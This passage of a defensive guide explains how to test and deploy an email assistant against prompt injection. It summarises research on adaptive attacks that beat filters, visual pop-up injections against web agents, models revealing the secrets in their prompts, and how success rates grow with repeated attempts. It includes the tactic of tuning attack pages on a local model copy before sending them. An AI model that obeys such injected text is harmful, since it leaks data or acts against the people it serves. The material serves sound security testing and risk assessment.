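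These percentages don't predict how often a stranger's email would succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they gave their search the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger wouldn't normally receive. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so small differences between rows mean little. None of the twelve defences restricts tool calls according to where each value came from, as CaMeL does, so the results don't apply to that kind of design. The researchers found that models used as graders can be fooled, and they checked all the successful attacks by hand.

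### What later tests have added

Later studies have also found a gap between static and adaptive tests, though often a smaller one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defences. With a small Qwen model, the average rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. With a small Llama model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did well in the static test, which again included PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign.

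The attacker's budget also matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack several models, including itself. Argon was also the most robust defender, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times but only 66% at the largest budget tested. The study's own attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios with at most 25 queries, while an existing attack program used for comparison broke 2. A test report that gives neither the attacker's budget nor its strength is hard to interpret.

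Zhang, Zhong and colleagues extended adaptive testing to agents that use websites in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026). They built 360 mock pages in which an ordinary-looking pop-up led to something harmful that a screenshot didn't show. One kind of agent received only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The adaptive attacker could revise each page over ten rounds. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the harmful action before a defence stopped it.

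Across all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 91.87% of the time against screenshot agents and 91.99% against the others. The table shows some individual results.

| Defence | Screenshot only, static | Screenshot only, adaptive | With page elements, static | With page elements, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested | 89.3% | not tested |
| WARD-2B, a classifier | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
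| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, which compares actions with the task | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Examples of careful reasoning in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Most of the defences had already failed against the static pages, so adaptation accounts for little of the 92% average. Adaptation mattered most against SnapGuard, which had looked like the best defence on the static pages. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on those pages came from a measure of visual complexity, so its good score had little to do with recognising the deception.

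The main tests used one small model, and a leading model might do better. But pages tuned against the small model also worked on two others without further changes, succeeding between 84% and 95% of the time on average. An attacker could therefore practise on his own copy of a similar assistant and send Priya only the finished page.

### How the risk grows with repeated attempts

If each of an attacker's attempts succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

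1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Claude Opus 5 has an attack success rate of 0.2% on one attempt, so the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%, for 15 attempts. Anthropic measured 2.0%. Other measured rates are also lower than the formula gives, some by much more. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from tests with extended reasoning.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if independent | Reported |
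|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, attacks from Gray Swan's competition | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 0% | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | Almost 100% | 57.1% |

The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that in one scenario out of 30 each attempt has a 6% chance of success, and that attacks never succeed in the other 29. The average is 0.2% per attempt. After 15 attempts, the attacker has a 60% chance of success in the weak scenario and none elsewhere, which averages 2.0%, the same as the figure for Opus 5. In general, if the scenarios have success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₘ with an average of *p̄*, then

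average of [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − *p̄*)ᵏ

and the two sides are equal, for more than one attempt, only if every scenario has the same rate. Attempts within a scenario may also resemble one another, so that once one has failed the next is likely to fail too.

In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 in a graphical interface, all the successful attacks occurred in one of the 14 scenarios. An attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. If the risk had been the same everywhere, about nine scenarios should have had at least one success. Because the successes were all in one scenario, the rate there was about 7.5% per attempt. The average would therefore understate the risk for a firm whose own use resembled that scenario.

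Attempts can depend on each other in the opposite way when an attacker learns from failures and improves later attempts. The 2.0% for Opus 5 doesn't include this effect. Although it allows for 15 attempts, it is a static result from a set of 1,130 attacks that people had written against other models. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an adaptive attacker got Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 to reveal all the secrets in their prompts within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed them all.

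The firm should therefore ask for the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts, rather than try to calculate it from a single-attempt rate.

### Why one score can't describe a product

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but by the 200th attempt attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of graphical interface scenarios. Anthropic says the real rate would probably be lower, because its scenarios were simple, the agent could always find the injection, and the attacker had been optimised against Claude. But those qualifications don't explain why the coding and graphical interface results differed so much. VentureBeat observes that the strongest result came from a narrow, constrained setting and the weakest from a broad, autonomous one.

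A new type of attack can change test results as much as a new setting can. In a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned, the attack success rate was 0.00%. Crosley reports that a later attack aimed specifically at the system succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, argues that both figures can be reported honestly because they measure different things. The commissioned test measured resistance to attacks written in advance. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence. Counted by scenario, a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, even for attacks of the same kind. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older model. With the safeguards off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models,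 so there was almost no room to measure what auto mode added.

The later figure also has limits. The main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%. The figure is the success rate of one attack, not the chance that an arbitrary attack will work. It does prove that the risk from a determined attacker was not zero.

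### Thousands of attacks may be only a few

A supplier may say it tested its product against thousands of successful attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to ask how many of those attacks were really different. The researchers used two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to collect successful attacks on small models, then trained the models to resist each collection.

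On one model, PISmith collected 7,132 attacks and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on each collection, then tested both models against three new kinds of attack. The most successful of these hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other model in 27.5%. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons.

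He and colleagues think both attackers found a few strategies that worked and kept rewording them. They measured how well each attacker's collection covered the strategies in a separate set of attacks, and coverage stopped improving early. An attacker that earned an extra reward for finding new strategies went on to cover more.

The evidence is fairly thin. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) points out that 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. A difference of eight tasks could be due to chance. Public collections clearly contain many duplicates, though. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged 20 collections and found that 48.8% of the 868,374 records were exact copies. Removing those copies still leaves the reworded duplicates. They also found that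 common agent benchmarks test only some of the methods for constructing an injection, and that attackers in one adaptive competition favoured methods those benchmarks rarely include.

Priya's firm should therefore sort its test attacks by how they work, report a success rate for each type and count the types as well as the attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) similarly argues for tracking the spread of attacks alongside their success rate. If one type makes up 90% of the attacks, a defence against that type alone can cut the overall success rate by up to 90%.

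### Measure the work that no longer gets done

He and colleagues also measured how the training affected performance on AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Their Llama model completed 40.2% of them before training. Of the four trained versions, the one that resisted attacks best, with a highest attack success rate of 15.0%, completed only 15.5%. Someone comparing the four by attack success rate alone would have chosen that version. Training doesn't always cause such a loss. The researchers' own method slightly raised a small Qwen model's completion rate on harmless tasks, from 61.86% to 64.95%, though persistent attackers still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks in the models tested against them.

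False alarms need the same attention, and the harmless test cases have to look like the attacks. Zhang and colleagues first tested the detectors on ordinary pages, some with a cookie banner. Most raised no alarms, but DeAction interrupted 43 of 60 runs by agents that received the page elements. After they retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, it stopped all the static attacks but also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other, up from 1.1% for both. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general, which a test on plain pages might never have revealed. For Priya's assistant, suitable harmless cases would include a real change of bank details, a security warning from the IT department and Tom's request for the date.

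A firm should sometimes accept slightly weaker protection in exchange for fewer false alarms. Anthropic's updated browser safeguards for Opus 4.6 raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic than the previous ones, but an attacker succeeded in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%) rather than one (0.26%). If people had been switching off the old safeguards because of the interruptions, the new ones could well prevent more harm.

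### When to test again

The firm should repeat the tests after every change of model, prompt, tool, filter or data source, even a small one. On one of Gray Swan's benchmarks, turning on extended reasoning raised the attack success rate within 100 attempts against Opus 4.6 from 14.8% to 21.7%, although Anthropic didn't find this pattern in its other tests. A full adaptive test after every edit to the system prompt would be too expensive, so the firm could run a few hundred stored cases automatically after each change and repeat the adaptive test only for a new model, tool or kind of source. It also makes sense to run the stored cases every week, because suppliers change their products without asking.

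Stored cases lose their value as developers tune the system to pass them. Anthropic addressed this in auto mode with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. Apollo shared attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never received. The classifier caught about half of these new attacks that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Priya's firm could do the same on a small scale by having someone outside the project keep a private set of attacks.

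A test that the system always passes also needs replacing. Anthropic retired one benchmark because its models had scored close to the maximum for several releases, which made it useless for telling them apart.

### Watch the assistant in use

Real attackers will try things that the testers didn't, so testing in effect continues after launch. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. The firm might keep any full text for a few days and only identifiers and hashes after that. He also points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early.

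If the log shows three refused messages in a week that all trace back to emails from one sender, someone should look at them before there is a fourth. Stopping an attacker early limits the number of attempts, and Argon's results show how much that can matter. Similarly, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, within a session. But an attacker who has practised elsewhere may need only one email, so a log with no failed calls doesn't prove that nobody has got in. The firm should also check a random sample of successful actions.

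When an attack does get through, the staff need to know what to do without holding a meeting first:

1. Switch off sending and writing to memory for every assistant that may have read the text. Reading can continue if nothing can leave the firm.
2. Save the original email and the log before anyone cleans up.
3. Use the origin labels to find and remove every passage, summary and memory note that came from the email.
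4. Work out what the assistant sent, and to whom. Warn the people affected and replace any exposed passwords or shared links.
5. Add the attack to the stored tests, repair the fault and run the full set before switching anything back on.

The firm should rehearse this once with a harmless planted email. The rehearsal might show, for instance, that nobody on duty has permission to switch off the mail tool.

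### Decide which risk to accept

David C advises being wary of any supplier that claims to stop prompt injection. Some risk will remain whatever Priya's firm buys, so it has to decide whether it can accept the risk left after its own safeguards. According to Schneier on Security, preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases, and the firm only has to judge one specific case.

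The firm can start by asking every supplier for attack success rates by setting and by number of attempts, as VentureBeat suggests. VentureBeat also suggests commissioning independent tests before deployment. If a supplier can't provide the rates, the firm should treat the risk as higher.

Suppose ten attackers a year target the firm, and each has a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds during the year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The 2.0% comes from a benchmark and the ten attackers are a guess, so the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, but it is precise enough for some decisions. The firm can tolerate an 18% chance of one slanted summary a year if Priya reads the original email before acting on anything important. The same chance of losing a client's contracts is too high, so the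 firm can't let that outcome depend on the model.

| Task | Worst result if the model is fooled | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise new mail | Priya believes a false message | Run it, with a link to each original email |
| Tell Tom the date of the visit | He receives a wrong date | Run it, with recipients and file permissions enforced by code |
| Send files to outsiders | A contract reaches a stranger | Let the assistant prepare a draft, and have Priya choose the recipient and attachment herself |
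| Change a supplier's bank details or pay an invoice | The firm pays a criminal | Don't use the assistant |

The last task fails because one successful attack would cost too much and because the assistant can't tell a true account number from a false one, as with the electricity bill in ROPE's test. A member of staff should phone the supplier on a number the firm already has.

The firm should also ask whether it needs a language model for the tasks that pass. If contractors mostly write to Priya to ask when the next site visit is, a shared calendar that they can read but not edit would give them the date, and there would be no model for an attacker's email to instruct.
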